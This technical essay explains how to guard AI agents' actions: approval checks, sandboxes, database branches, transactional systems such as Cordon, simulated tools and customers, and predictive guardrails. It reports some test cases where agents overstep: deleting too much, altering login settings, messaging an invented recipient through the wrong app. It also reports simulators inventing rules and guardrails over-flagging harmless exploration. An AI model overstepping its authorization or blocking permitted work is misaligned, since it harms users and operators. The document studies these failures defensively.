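Jiang and colleagues built web pages that changed while an agent was deciding what to do. In one test, the user wanted a ticket if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked. All ten open-source agents in the study acted on the outdated information. Three of them did better when only the layout changed, because they picked out buttons by their identity in the page's code rather than their position on the screen.

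On one of the agents, the researchers added a monitor that watched the page for changes and a check just before each click. If anything relevant had changed, the program cancelled the click and alerted the user. The agent had previously failed in all 14 test cases, but with the check it failed in none of them over ten runs each. Instructing the agent to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The page can still change in the gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, and the check also cancels actions because of harmless changes such as a new advertisement.

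That last gap closes only if the system making the change also does the checking. Kubernetes supports this for updates. Each object has a version identifier, and a client can include the identifier from its earlier read when it sends an update. If the object has changed since that read, the server rejects the update.

Terraform extends the idea to a whole plan. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that running the apply command on its own creates a new plan, even if the user has already previewed one. The new plan may differ from the one they reviewed. To apply the reviewed plan, they have to save it to a file and apply that file. The file includes a fingerprint of the records the plan relied on. According to a forum answer in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the fingerprint consists of an identifier for the series of records and a serial number that rises with each new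 version. Terraform will not apply the plan unless both match the latest records. HashiCorp's hosted version also requires a person to confirm every saved plan.

The serial number tracks Terraform's own records, so it would presumably miss a change someone just made by hand in the cloud provider's control panel. Terraform can also reject a plan because of an unrelated update. The reviewer then has to find out what changed, but Terraform can't compare two plans directly. A forum answer in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests making a fresh plan and comparing the text of the two.

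With agents, a preview can also go wrong because the agent may not repeat the command it previewed. In Yagubyan's repeated runs, the arguments of tool calls varied more than the choice of tools. If the shop's agent gets the manager's approval and then writes the deletion command again, it may write a different one. It is safer for the program to store the previewed command and run that stored copy after approval, without going back to the model. If the agent has to make the call itself, the program should refuse any call that doesn't match the stored one.

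### Forty accounts or four thousand

Suppose the shop has 4,000 trade customers, and the manager asks the agent to delete the inactive ones. On Monday evening, the agent previews a command that deletes trade accounts with no activity since October 1, 2024. The command matches 40 accounts and the manager approves it, but on Tuesday morning the same command matches all 4,000.

This could happen in two ways. An overnight import from the accounting system might have replaced every trade customer's last-activity date with January 1, 1970, which many programs use when a date is missing. The command is the same, but every trade account now looks inactive. Or the data might be unchanged, but the connection timed out on Tuesday and the agent left out the date when it rewrote the command. In both cases the preview was correct on Monday, so reading it more carefully would not have helped.

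| Check just before the deletion | After the bad import | After the agent drops the date |
|---|---|---|
| Is the command identical to the previewed one? | Misses the error | Stops it |
| Does the data match its fingerprint? | Stops it | Misses the error |
| Does the command still match exactly 40 accounts? | Stops it | Stops it |

The count can miss a swap, even though it looks like the best of these checks. If one customer logs in overnight and another passes the two-year mark, the command still matches 40 accounts, including one the manager never saw. The shop could save the 40 account numbers from the preview and have the program delete only those accounts, and only if each record is unchanged. The program should check and delete in one transaction so that nothing can change in between.

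A fixed limit is a useful backstop. GitHub's specification lets users cap how many operations of each type an agent may request, and if a batch exceeds the cap, nothing in it runs. But this cap counts requests, and the shop's agent can delete 4,000 accounts with a single command. The shop would have to cap the number of records affected instead.

The manager also needs a preview that makes a bad command look wrong. "Delete inactive trade accounts: OK" would read the same for 40 accounts as for 4,000. A better preview would be "Delete 40 of 4,000 trade accounts and 310 linked orders; latest activity September 12, 2024; emails not included in this preview." The manager can compare the 40 with the total, and this check works better if they wrote down a rough estimate beforehand. The latest activity date comes from the account closest to the cut-off, where a mistake in the rule is most likely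 to appear. The manager should be able to open the full list and the exact command, with the date filled in. A few accounts with unusually large or recent orders are worth showing first, since a random sample could easily miss them.

If a check fails on Tuesday, the program should show the manager the old and new results side by side (40 accounts at approval, 4,000 now) and whether the command or the data changed. A busy manager who sees only a message that the approval has expired may well approve the new preview without reading it.

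## Acting on a copy and committing the result later

The shop's agent can carry out the whole clean-up on a copy while production stays unchanged. Someone then inspects the result and either discards the copy or commits it, which applies the changes to production.

Working on a copy and committing the result later is practical only if the copy is easy enough to make for a single task. The environment also has to hold back any emails the agent sends while it works, and the result has to fit into a production system that has probably changed in the meantime.

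### Ways to copy a system

A staging environment copies the most. The shop would need a second web server, a second database and a mail service that delivers nothing. Someone has to pay for these machines and repeat every production change on them. Copying the data also takes time and storage. In *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), copying a large test table the ordinary way took 114.6 seconds and used 34 GB.

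A container is lighter and runs a program apart from the rest of the machine, with its own view of files and running programs. Operators start one from a saved image, let the agent's tools run inside it, and delete it afterward. Every run gets the same clean start, but the image usually contains software and not current customer data.

Coding agents mostly need a copy of a folder. A common method is a git worktree, a second working folder for the same project. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), this duplicates every file, even those the agent never touches, and it suits text better than databases or design files. The alternative is copy-on-write, where the agent sees the whole folder but the system copies a file only when the agent first changes it.

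An overlay lets an agent change files without touching the originals by storing the changed ones in a separate layer, with markers that hide deleted ones. BranchFS, an overlay from Wang and Zheng's *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), creates a new copy in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder holds 100 files or 10,000. Committing 1 KB of changes takes about as long, and committing 1 MB takes 2.1 milliseconds. Reading files slows from 8,800 MB per second to 1,655, though a shortcut for unchanged files brings the speed back up to 7,236. The delays would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for each response from its model. The overlay doesn't cover links to absolute paths outside the folder, which lead to the original files.

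A snapshot records a system's state at one moment, so that operators can return to it or start several copies from it. Files are easier to capture than the memory of running programs, which the snapshot must also include if the agent has started a database server or a long calculation. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a container-like sandbox that takes incremental snapshots, storing only the files and memory that have changed since the last one. In *Planarian* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call on nine system-administration tasks. Full snapshots added 20% to the completion time, and incremental ones added 1%. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, the figures were 59% and less than 3%.

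A database branch applies copy-on-write to tables. The branch starts as a set of pointers to the existing data, and only the agent's changes take up new space. Gou and colleagues took 114.6 seconds to copy a table but 0.2 seconds to branch it, and the branch used 314 KB. Most of that team works for the company that makes the database, so an outside comparison is useful.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested several other databases that offer branches or quick copies. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching to one, largely because it starts a separate server for each branch. Dolt's branches all share one server, and its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as the number of branches and changes grew. Neon's cloud service also allowed only 20 live branches at a time. No system finished all five of the simulated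 agent workloads within two hours.

Those workloads, with up to 1,000 branches at once, are much heavier than the shop's, and one agent on one branch would probably be fine on either system. Two other details matter more for a small business. On a database that runs all its branches on one server, the agent's heavy queries compete with everyone else's. The fast cloning built into PostgreSQL 18, a widely used free database, doesn't work while anyone is connected to the original, so the shop would have to take its website offline briefly.

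### Real, masked or synthetic data

A branch of the live database contains every customer's real name, address and orders. The agent sends some of this data to the model's provider, and test systems often have weaker passwords and more people with access. Operators can avoid exposing real customer data by masking it, which means replacing personal details with invented ones, or by generating synthetic data from scratch.

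Generated and masked data both tend to lack the odd records that cause agents to make mistakes. The shop's real data might include two family members who share an email address, an account with no last-login date because the customer always phones, and a postcode in the name column. A generator that follows the database's rules will produce none of these unless someone thinks to include them. Masking can remove them too. If the masking program gives every account a new, well-formed email address, the family members no longer share one, and testers can't find out whether the agent would email them twice or delete the wrong account.

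Some tasks consist entirely of dealing with odd records. Gou and colleagues give the example of an agent that repairs a table full of duplicates, malformed fields and inconsistent records. The agent would have nothing to repair in tidy synthetic data.

Careful masking preserves more of the real data's flaws. The program can replace each real value with the same fake one everywhere, so that shared addresses stay shared and orders still match their customers. It can leave blanks blank, keep malformed values malformed and leave dates unchanged, since the shop's definition of "inactive" depends on them. Comparing the number of blanks and duplicates before and after masking is a quick check. Notes fields are harder to mask because staff may have typed anything there, and a program that empties them also removes text like "orders by phone, do not delete". Some privacy risk remains, since a person's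 exact order dates can identify them even without a name.

Masking also makes a branch take up more storage. The program has to rewrite nearly every row of a customer table to mask it, so the database can no longer share those rows with the original and the branch grows toward the size of a full copy. The shop could mask one copy each night and branch from that, but it would then be working with yesterday's data. It also couldn't merge changed rows from a masked branch into production, because fake names would overwrite real ones. It could only carry over decisions, such as a list of account numbers to delete.

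A masked copy is probably good enough for developing the shop's agent. There is a stronger case for using real data in the last run before the real deletion, with access restricted as tightly as in production.

### How Cordon holds a task back

Copying solves the problem only for what is in the copy. An agent that works in a perfect branch of the database can still send 1,240 real emails. Cordon, a research prototype from June 2026, puts both kinds of change under one control by treating the agent's whole task as a transaction. *Cordon* divides the process into three phases:

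1. **Prepare.** A layer between the agent and its tools catches each call. Changes to local files go into "shadow state", a private version of the workspace. The agent's later reads use this version, so it sees its own changes and nobody else does. When the agent runs a command, Cordon copies the workspace into a temporary folder, runs the command there with the network off by default, and records which files changed. Messages and other external actions go into an "outbox", which stores the recipient and content without sending anything.
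2. **Validate.** When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks all the file changes and waiting messages together, along with a record of which earlier results each one came from.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the shadow state, cancels the messages and keeps a record. It can also hold one action until a person approves it.

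The commit condition is:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C<sub>t</sub>*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *T* is the transaction, *E* is its set of external effects, and *W* and *D* are its local writes and deletions. *C<sub>t</sub>* stands for the rules that apply at time *t*: what the user currently wants, what the agent has permission to do, and the operator's policy. In words, Cordon may commit a task only if the task as a whole satisfies the current rules, every external effect is still waiting in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo every local change. The rules have a time subscript because they can change during a long task. If at noon the manager withdraws permission to send emails, Cordon can no longer commit an email task that began at eleven.

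The main example shows why Cordon checks the whole task. An agent investigating an outage reads log files that happen to contain an API key, a secret code that gives access to another service. It summarizes the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is normal by itself. But the summary came from a result containing a secret, and the message came from the summary:

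*o*<sub>log</sub> → *o*<sub>summary</sub> → *e*<sub>slack</sub>

A filter that scans outgoing messages for the exact key would miss a key that was reworded, encoded or split in the summary. Cordon instead follows the arrows and forbids any path from a secret to an outside destination that isn't authorized to receive it, whether or not the key's text is still there. The drawback is false alarms. A summary that says only "the payment service timed out 14 times" also came from the log, so Cordon would presumably stop it too, or ask someone to approve it.

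### The test on 45 risky workflows

The researchers tried Cordon on 45 tasks that lead an agent toward a harmful action. In one, a routine-looking helper command quietly changes the settings for remote logins. In another, which resembles the shop's problem, a clean-up command stays inside the folder it has permission to change but deletes far too much. Cordon checks all the pending deletions together and aborts because they exceed a limit.

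With no protection, the agent committed the violation in all 45 workflows. Adapted versions of existing defenses stopped 14 violations before commit, detected 5 only after the damage and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

The result shows that the design works on the problems it was made for. Cordon's perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because the same team built both the system and the workflows, which cover the kinds of violation that Cordon's rules describe. The comparison also favors Cordon over the existing defenses. The 45 workflows combine nine types of defense with five types of risk, and each defense was tested on only its own five cases. An operator who used several defenses at once might have stopped more than 14.

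Some evidence suggests that Cordon doesn't interfere with harmless work. On a subset of one standard benchmark, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of another, it scored 100% both ways. Tasks in the risky workflows took about 23% longer on average, including the wait for approval, when someone approved every flagged action. They took 7.5% less time when Cordon rejected risky actions outright, because those runs ended early.

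Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Restoring files with Git took 10.99 milliseconds and typically left 73 differences behind, because Git doesn't track every file a command creates. Cordon's rollback is faster partly because it does much of the work beforehand. The whole sequence of failed step, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and about 100 with Git, but for an agent, a clean rollback matters far more than the extra time.

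Cordon's guarantees cover only the tools it can observe. It either blocks an unsupported plugin or records that the plugin crossed the boundary, but it can't undo what the plugin did. Its shadow state consists of files and some settings, so the shop would presumably still need a branch of its customer database.

### Two other designs

Guo and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to remote systems by letting the agent's changes take effect immediately. Their system from September 2026, Planarian, saves "statepoints", each of which includes the agent's files, its running programs and its current position in a log of calls to remote services. To return to a statepoint, Planarian works backward through the log, undoing each remote change, and then restores the files and programs.

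The prototype can do this for changes to SQL databases, which store data in tables. Before the agent deletes or edits rows, Planarian saves their old contents in the same database transaction. Afterward it records which rows changed. It can then restore deleted or edited rows and remove added ones. If it can't determine how to reverse a call, it blocks the call, so an agent under Planarian couldn't email the shop's customers at all.

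Planarian's design relies on nobody else changing the agent's part of the database, but in a shop, customers change it too. If the agent deletes a customer's account and restores it five minutes later, the customer can't log in during those five minutes. If the agent edits a customer's record and the customer then updates their phone number, restoring the old row could erase the new number. Planarian therefore seems better suited to a private test database or a branch than to production.

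When Planarian restores an earlier state, it leaves the agent's conversation intact and adds a description of the restored state and of what earlier attempts led to. Without this description, the agent might rely on changes that no longer exist or make the same mistake again.

In Planarian's video game tests, an agent that could return to earlier saved states scored 15 times as much in a Mario game as one that couldn't, and 1.4 times as much in two other games. Part of the gain may come from timing, because taking snapshots without ever going back also raised the scores. On 50 database tasks, saving and restoring both local and remote state added 3% to the time. The database tests replayed recorded actions, so they don't show whether agents make fewer harmful changes.

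*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) proposes that agents offer the same guarantees as database transactions, but it tests a narrower system, ACID-Agent, which analyzes data files in repeated cycles. In each cycle, ACID-Agent explores the data with read-only code, runs a step of the analysis and checks it. If the step passes, ACID-Agent adds the result to a workspace without overwriting earlier entries. If the step fails, ACID-Agent deletes the step's files, removes the step from the agent's memory and retries it up to twice.

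ACID-Agent's check is quite different from Cordon's rules. It looks for errors, has a model review the work, and uses a small second model to judge whether the code follows from the evidence. It compares the probability that the small model assigns to the code when given the exploration results with the probability it assigns without them. If the results make little difference, the agent may have written the code from habit, so it has to retry. This could catch an analysis that ignores the phone orders, but it can't establish that the manager authorized a deletion.

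On 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0% with the same underlying model. ACID-Agent took 22.8 coding steps per task, compared with 9.4 for Claude Code. Within one subject area, ACID-Agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers let failed steps stay in the workspace and the agent's memory. This suggests that discarding failed work helps an agent reason, apart from any effect on safety. Sun and colleagues also propose compensating for outside actions that fail, but they didn't test this.

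| | What it saves | What it can undo | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cordon* | File changes, unsent external actions, and links between results | File changes and unsent actions, until commit | Stopped 45 of 45 risky workflows |
| Guo and colleagues | Files, running programs, and a position in the log of remote calls | Files, programs, and supported SQL changes | Added 1–3% to task time |
| Sun and colleagues | Steps that passed a check | A failed step's files and its traces in the agent's memory | Scored 74.6% against 64.0% on data analysis |

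Only the first of these results is about preventing harm. An operator worried about emails and payments needs something like Cordon's outbox, because the other two have no tested way to hold an external action until someone has checked it.

### Held messages and sent ones

Holding an email in an outbox is safe, but the agent gets no feedback from it. The email doesn't bounce, the mail service doesn't reject it for having too many recipients, and no customer replies that they ordered by phone last week. If the agent plans to email customers, wait two weeks and delete only the accounts of those who don't object, it can't get past the first step.

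The shop could split the task there. The agent prepares the emails, the manager checks them and the outbox releases them. Two weeks later, a second task starts with the real replies. The manager can then no longer inspect everything before anything happens, but some tasks don't allow that anyway. Operators could also invent the replies, which turns the run into a simulation.

After an email goes out, the shop can only compensate for it. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip. The agent can get a refund for the held flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email. The idea of compensation comes from databases, where a "saga" breaks a long job into steps and pairs each with an action that makes up for it. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, the compensating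 action needs its own permissions, can itself fail and may not reverse every consequence. If the shop wrongly tells a customer that their account is gone, it can restore the account and apologize, but the customer may already have moved to a competitor.

Sometimes the shop won't know whether there is anything to compensate for. Suppose the mail service sends a message, but the connection drops before it can confirm. The agent sees an error and may try again. If it does, the customer gets two emails. The usual remedy is to give each message a unique key so the service can recognize and ignore a repeat. The service has to support this, and careful records at the shop's end can't replace that support. Cordon attaches such keys to its outbox entries. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

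*Agent libOS* (2026) compares several systems and similarly concludes that guarantees about outside effects always depend on a specific mechanism, such as a compensating action or a record of completed calls. Few systems have such a mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback.

### Bringing the result back

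While the agent works on its copy, customers keep ordering. If the shop replaced the live database with the finished branch, it would lose every order placed since the branch began.

Wang and Zheng avoid the problem by making the original read-only while copies of it exist. Several agents can try different solutions, and the system accepts the first one committed and invalidates the rest. This is reasonable for a folder of code that only the agents use, but not for a shop's order records, because the shop can't stop taking orders while an agent works.

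The database from Gou and colleagues merges instead. It compares three versions of each row: the one from when the branch began, the one in the branch and the one in production. If only one side changed a row, the database keeps that change. If both sides changed the same row in different ways, there is a conflict, and the user chooses one of three policies in advance. Suppose the agent deleted an account in the branch and its owner logged in to the live site an hour later, which updated the last-login date:

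- FAIL cancels the whole merge, so nothing happens to any account.
- SKIP keeps the production version, so the customer keeps the account.
- ACCEPT takes the branch's version and deletes a customer who has just come back.

For a deletion, SKIP looks right for this customer, but it hides the disagreement. FAIL is safer for a first attempt, though on a busy site there may always be some conflict. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle. Merging 1,000 changed rows took 0.35 seconds and merging a million took 16 seconds, although only the branch had changed in that test.

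A merge can also go through without a conflict and still be wrong. Suppose the agent deletes a customer on its branch while that customer phones in an order, and the shop's software adds a row to the orders table in production without changing the customer's record. No row changed on both sides, so comparing rows reveals no conflict. The merge then either leaves an order without a customer or, if the database enforces the link between them, fails with an error. Gou and colleagues compare only whole rows for now and treat conflicts of meaning as an open problem.

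The alternative is to redo the work on a fresh copy, but that takes another full run, the agent may decide differently, and production will have changed again by the end. It makes more sense for the shop to keep the agent's list of account numbers and recheck each account against production before deleting it, as with an approved preview. This works because deletions are easy to describe as a list. If the agent had reorganized the whole customer table, the shop would have to merge the changes or do the work at night with the website closed.

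## Simulated tools, users and websites

The shop can't branch its email provider's software the way it can branch its own database, because that software runs on the provider's servers and the shop sees only the response to each call. Customers are even harder to copy. If the manager wants to see how the agent handles a bounced message or an angry reply before any real email goes out, someone has to make up the bounce and the reply.

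A language model can simulate a tool by reading each call and making up a response. Alternatively, a programmer or a model can write code that imitates the tool, and the agent calls that code instead. A model can also predict what a web page or screen would look like after an action, so an agent doing real work can compare several actions before performing one.

### Models that play the tool

In ToolEmu, a simulator from 2023, GPT-4 made up the responses of 311 tools while agents worked through 144 test cases covering nine kinds of risk. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be real risks. That figure doesn't show how many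 mistakes went unnoticed, perhaps because an invented tool was more forgiving than a real one.

Later designs limit what the model can make up. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a model simulates the environment from a written scenario that lists each possible action, its preconditions and the exact form of its result. For each call, the model checks that the action exists and that its preconditions hold, works out the result, updates the state and returns a response in the required format. If the agent sets a phone to Do Not Disturb, for example, later queries should show that setting. The simulating model can't see how the researchers will grade the agent. The paper calls this model a "deterministic executor", but a language model can still misapply a rule or fail to update part of the state.

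Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how often that happens. They define a model's ability to simulate an environment as how accurately it predicts both the response to an action and the resulting state, given the current state and the code behind the action. For their test, they ran tools written in Python and recorded the state before and after each call. Each model then received the earlier state *s*, the call *a* and the tool's code *c*, and had to predict the response *ô* and a list of changes *Δ̂*:

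(*ô*, *Δ̂*) = *f*(*s*, *a*, *c*)

*ŝ*′ = Apply(*s*, *Δ̂*)

The second line applies the predicted changes to the earlier state. A prediction counts as correct only if the resulting state *ŝ*′ exactly matches the one the real code produced. The researchers scored the response separately, also by exact match.

The main test used 400 calls from 167 environments. When a call should have changed nothing, all seven models got the state right at least 99% of the time. When it should have changed something, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did best, at 23.0%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and MiniMax-M2.7 each scored 22.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 came last at 10.0%. Letting the models reason before answering raised DeepSeek's score to 19.0%, but the best score was only 24.7%.

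A larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, shows where the models failed:

| Changes the call should make | Correct state, range over seven models | Correct response, range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 23–56% |

The partial recovery at seven changes probably comes from repetitive updates. In the main test, the models did well when a call made the same change many times, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, but badly when it changed several different records. For instance, verifying a one-time password required five updates in three places, and no model got them all right. For the shop, a model might be better at simulating a call that marks forty accounts as inactive than one that closes a single account, where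 orders, invoices and mailing preferences all need different changes.

Some of these failures are due to strict scoring. One model found all five updates for the password but got the time of verification wrong by 34 seconds, which counted as a wrong state. The model had no clock, so it couldn't know the exact time. Values like this appeared in about a quarter of the failed predictions with at least three changes, and a practical simulator could get them from an ordinary program.

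Other errors would matter a great deal in a test run. DeepSeek rejected a request to complete a task because the task was "already completed", although the state it had just received listed the task as in progress. Models also rejected valid calls by inventing rules that weren't in the code. They often left out new records that a call should have added, such as log entries.

When a simulator gets the state wrong, its response is often still correct. On calls with five changes in the main test, GLM-5 matched the response 90% of the time and the state 2% of the time. An agent that reads "account closed" has no reason to suspect that the simulated account is still open, and the error can affect every later step. Checking whether the simulator's messages are plausible would not catch the error.

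The researchers also trained a small model specifically for simulation. It got the state right in 45.3% of the 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best large model, but its accuracy with five changes was still only 2%.

All these models had the tool's code. Operators who have the code can often run it instead of simulating it, but they usually don't have the code for another company's service. Predicting a service's behavior from its documentation is probably harder than predicting it from code, though newer models may do better at both.

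### Replicas built from recorded calls

A model that writes a simulated tool as a program has to work out the rules only once. The program then applies them the same way every time, and a programmer can read and correct it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, used this method to test agents on personal apps such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. Testing on real accounts would have exposed private data and made the results hard to reproduce. They built each replica in three steps:

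1. People set up test accounts on the real service and write valid calls for each tool. They run the calls and record the responses.
2. A model alters those calls so that they should fail, for example by leaving out a required field or combining arguments that contradict each other. The researchers run these too, and a second model checks that each error message fits the fault.
3. A model reads the recorded calls and the tool's input format, then writes a Python program that behaves the same way. The program keeps its data in a file of users, chats and calendar events, so an event that the agent deletes stays deleted.

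The deliberate failures matter because documentation often omits a service's unwritten limits and exact error messages. To check the replicas, the researchers took 50 real calls to Lark's tools, half of which had succeeded. For each call, they rebuilt the state that preceded it and ran the call on the replica. The replica succeeded or failed as the real tool had in 47 cases (94%). Simulated tools built from documentation alone did so in 29 cases (58%), rejecting 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepting 8 of the 25 invalid ones.

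This is good evidence for recording real calls, though the test covered only 50 calls to one app. Agreement on success or failure is also easier to achieve than the exact match of states in *EnvSimBench*, and rebuilding the state before every call prevents earlier errors from carrying over.

A replica can reproduce only behavior that someone recorded or that the model predicted correctly. If the shop records a dozen calls to its mail service, the replica may accept 1,240 messages when the real service would block the account after a thousand. Recording the calls sends real messages, so the shop would need a test account and addresses that belong to its own staff. It would also have to record the calls again whenever the mail service changed.

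Replicas let an agent make mistakes without affecting real people. In one task, the user asked the agent to tell their supervisor about a health problem and request leave. The supervisor used Lark, but the agent sent the message through another app, WeCom, to a recipient it had made up. On a real account, that message might have gone to a stranger. A log of blocked calls would also have shown the wrong recipient, but the replica showed that the agent then stopped without noticing its mistake.

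### Why simulated customers are too easy

A few dozen recorded calls aren't enough to write a program that imitates a customer, so most simulators use a language model instead. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can stand in for real customers. They used tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests from a customer played by a model.

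Researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to role-play the customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three separate groups each covered every task. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and the benchmark measured success by comparing the final database with the expected one.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. It did worse than with people when the customer was one of four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following the role instructions. One of the models sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

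The researchers say that simulators create an "easy mode" by removing much of what makes customer service difficult. Real customers often wrote fragments and gave information only when the agent asked. When the agent asked one man for his details, he typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later he wasn't sure which order he meant. GPT-4o, playing the same man, gave his name and postcode in full sentences and finished in three turns instead of eight. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs.

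People and GPT-4o also reacted differently when things went wrong. After the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip. GPT-4o suggested a different approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These percentages come from matching words and phrases across whole conversations, so they don't prove that the agent's mistakes caused the difference.

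Overly cooperative simulated customers are a particular problem for safety tests, because agents often overstep when a request is ambiguous. If the customer gives the order number at once, the request is no longer ambiguous, and the agent never has the chance to cancel the wrong order.

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four measure behavior, one measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its rates with people, and one compares ratings of the conversations. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people.

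The gap was much smaller for success rates than for behavior. On tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate differed by about 8 percentage points on average between groups of people, and by about 10 points between people and GPT-4o. Some simulators may therefore give a fair estimate of how often an agent succeeds, even though they talk very differently from customers. Using them to find out which mistakes the agent makes would be riskier.

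Feedback from models was also unreliable. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it gave much higher scores for how human the agent seemed and how willing a customer would be to use it again. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale, although it gave slightly lower scores than people did for completing the task.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's own database check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Neither judgment is clearly right. The check can reject a valid alternative solution, and later audits found faulty tasks in this version of the benchmark. But a customer can't see the database and may leave satisfied after the agent has broken a rule.

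Telling the simulator to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it hedged too much, and its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

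The human data also has limits. The participants were playing a part, and someone who has really lost a suitcase may behave worse. GPT-5 also screened the conversations for quality, and in a check on 51 of them it wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject the messier conversations, real customers may be harder to deal with than the study suggests. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The shop could do this cheaply by asking a few employees to play customers who phone in their orders and don't know their account numbers.

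### Predicting the outcome before acting

An agent can also use a simulation while it works on a real system. In lookahead, the agent proposes several actions, a model (often called a world model) predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule picks the one to perform. *R-WoM* (2025) gives the usual reason for using lookahead with agents that operate a computer: they can't explore by trial and error when many actions are hard or impossible to undo.

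A model can predict the result of a web agent's action without reproducing the whole page. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes several designs that do this. In WMA, the model describes in words what would change on the page. The survey reports that WMA was competitive with agents that search through many sequences of actions, at much lower cost. SimuRA summarizes each predicted state in words and completed more browsing tasks than an agent that chose its actions directly. WebDreamer prompts a general language model to predict the results, so it needs no extra training, but its predictions got worse as it looked further ahead.

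Looking further ahead also takes more computation. If the model considers three candidate actions and predicts two steps ahead for each, it makes at least six predictions per real action, or 120 over a twenty-step task, not counting any scoring.

Simple lookahead has to choose one of the candidates even if all of them are bad. Suppose the shop's agent proposes three ways to delete the inactive accounts and email their owners, and all three start with the deletion. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a second model judges each predicted outcome and gives its reasons. If no candidate is good enough, the agent receives the reasons and proposes new candidates. Here the reason might be that the deletion would also remove the email addresses, and the agent could then propose saving the addresses first.

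Agents don't always benefit from a simulator, even when its predictions are accurate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), nine models could try out actions in an exact clone of their environment. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. The clone's predictions were correct, so any failure to benefit came from how the agents used it. Most models did worse on average with access to the clone, except for the GPT-5 family. Some hardly ever used it. Others tried only one option, or ignored the result because they were confident in their own reasoning. Requiring agents to simulate didn't reliably help either. These tasks are quite unlike office work, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will use a simulator well.

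Operators can instead give the prediction to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks or redirects dangerous actions. *SafePred* (2026) found that predictions helped such a check recognize risks that appear only after several steps, and made a computer-use agent based on GPT-4o safer. The results depended on the predicting model, and open-weight models without special training often treated reasonable exploration as high risk. A guardrail using such a model might block an agent from opening a settings page to see what it contains, and the user would soon be tempted to switch the guardrail off.

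*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), however, compared different degrees of reliance on a world model and found that safety did not steadily improve as reliance grew. The two results are compatible if a guardrail helps when its predictions are good and hurts when they aren't. An operator would have to measure both how many risky actions the guardrail catches and how many of its warnings are correct, because a guardrail that flags every action catches all the risky ones.

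Lookahead is weakest when the same model proposes an action and predicts its effect. If the shop's agent misses that deleting an account also deletes its orders, it may propose the deletion and then predict that the orders will survive. Comparing three candidates won't help, because the same error affects all three predictions and none of them adds new information about the database. WebDreamer has this weakness if the agent and the simulation use the same model.

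Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models often make the same ones. In *EnvSimBench*, four models from different companies assigned a piece of returned equipment the same wrong status, which sounded sensible but didn't appear in the code. Three models rejected the same wildlife observations because they treated valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid.

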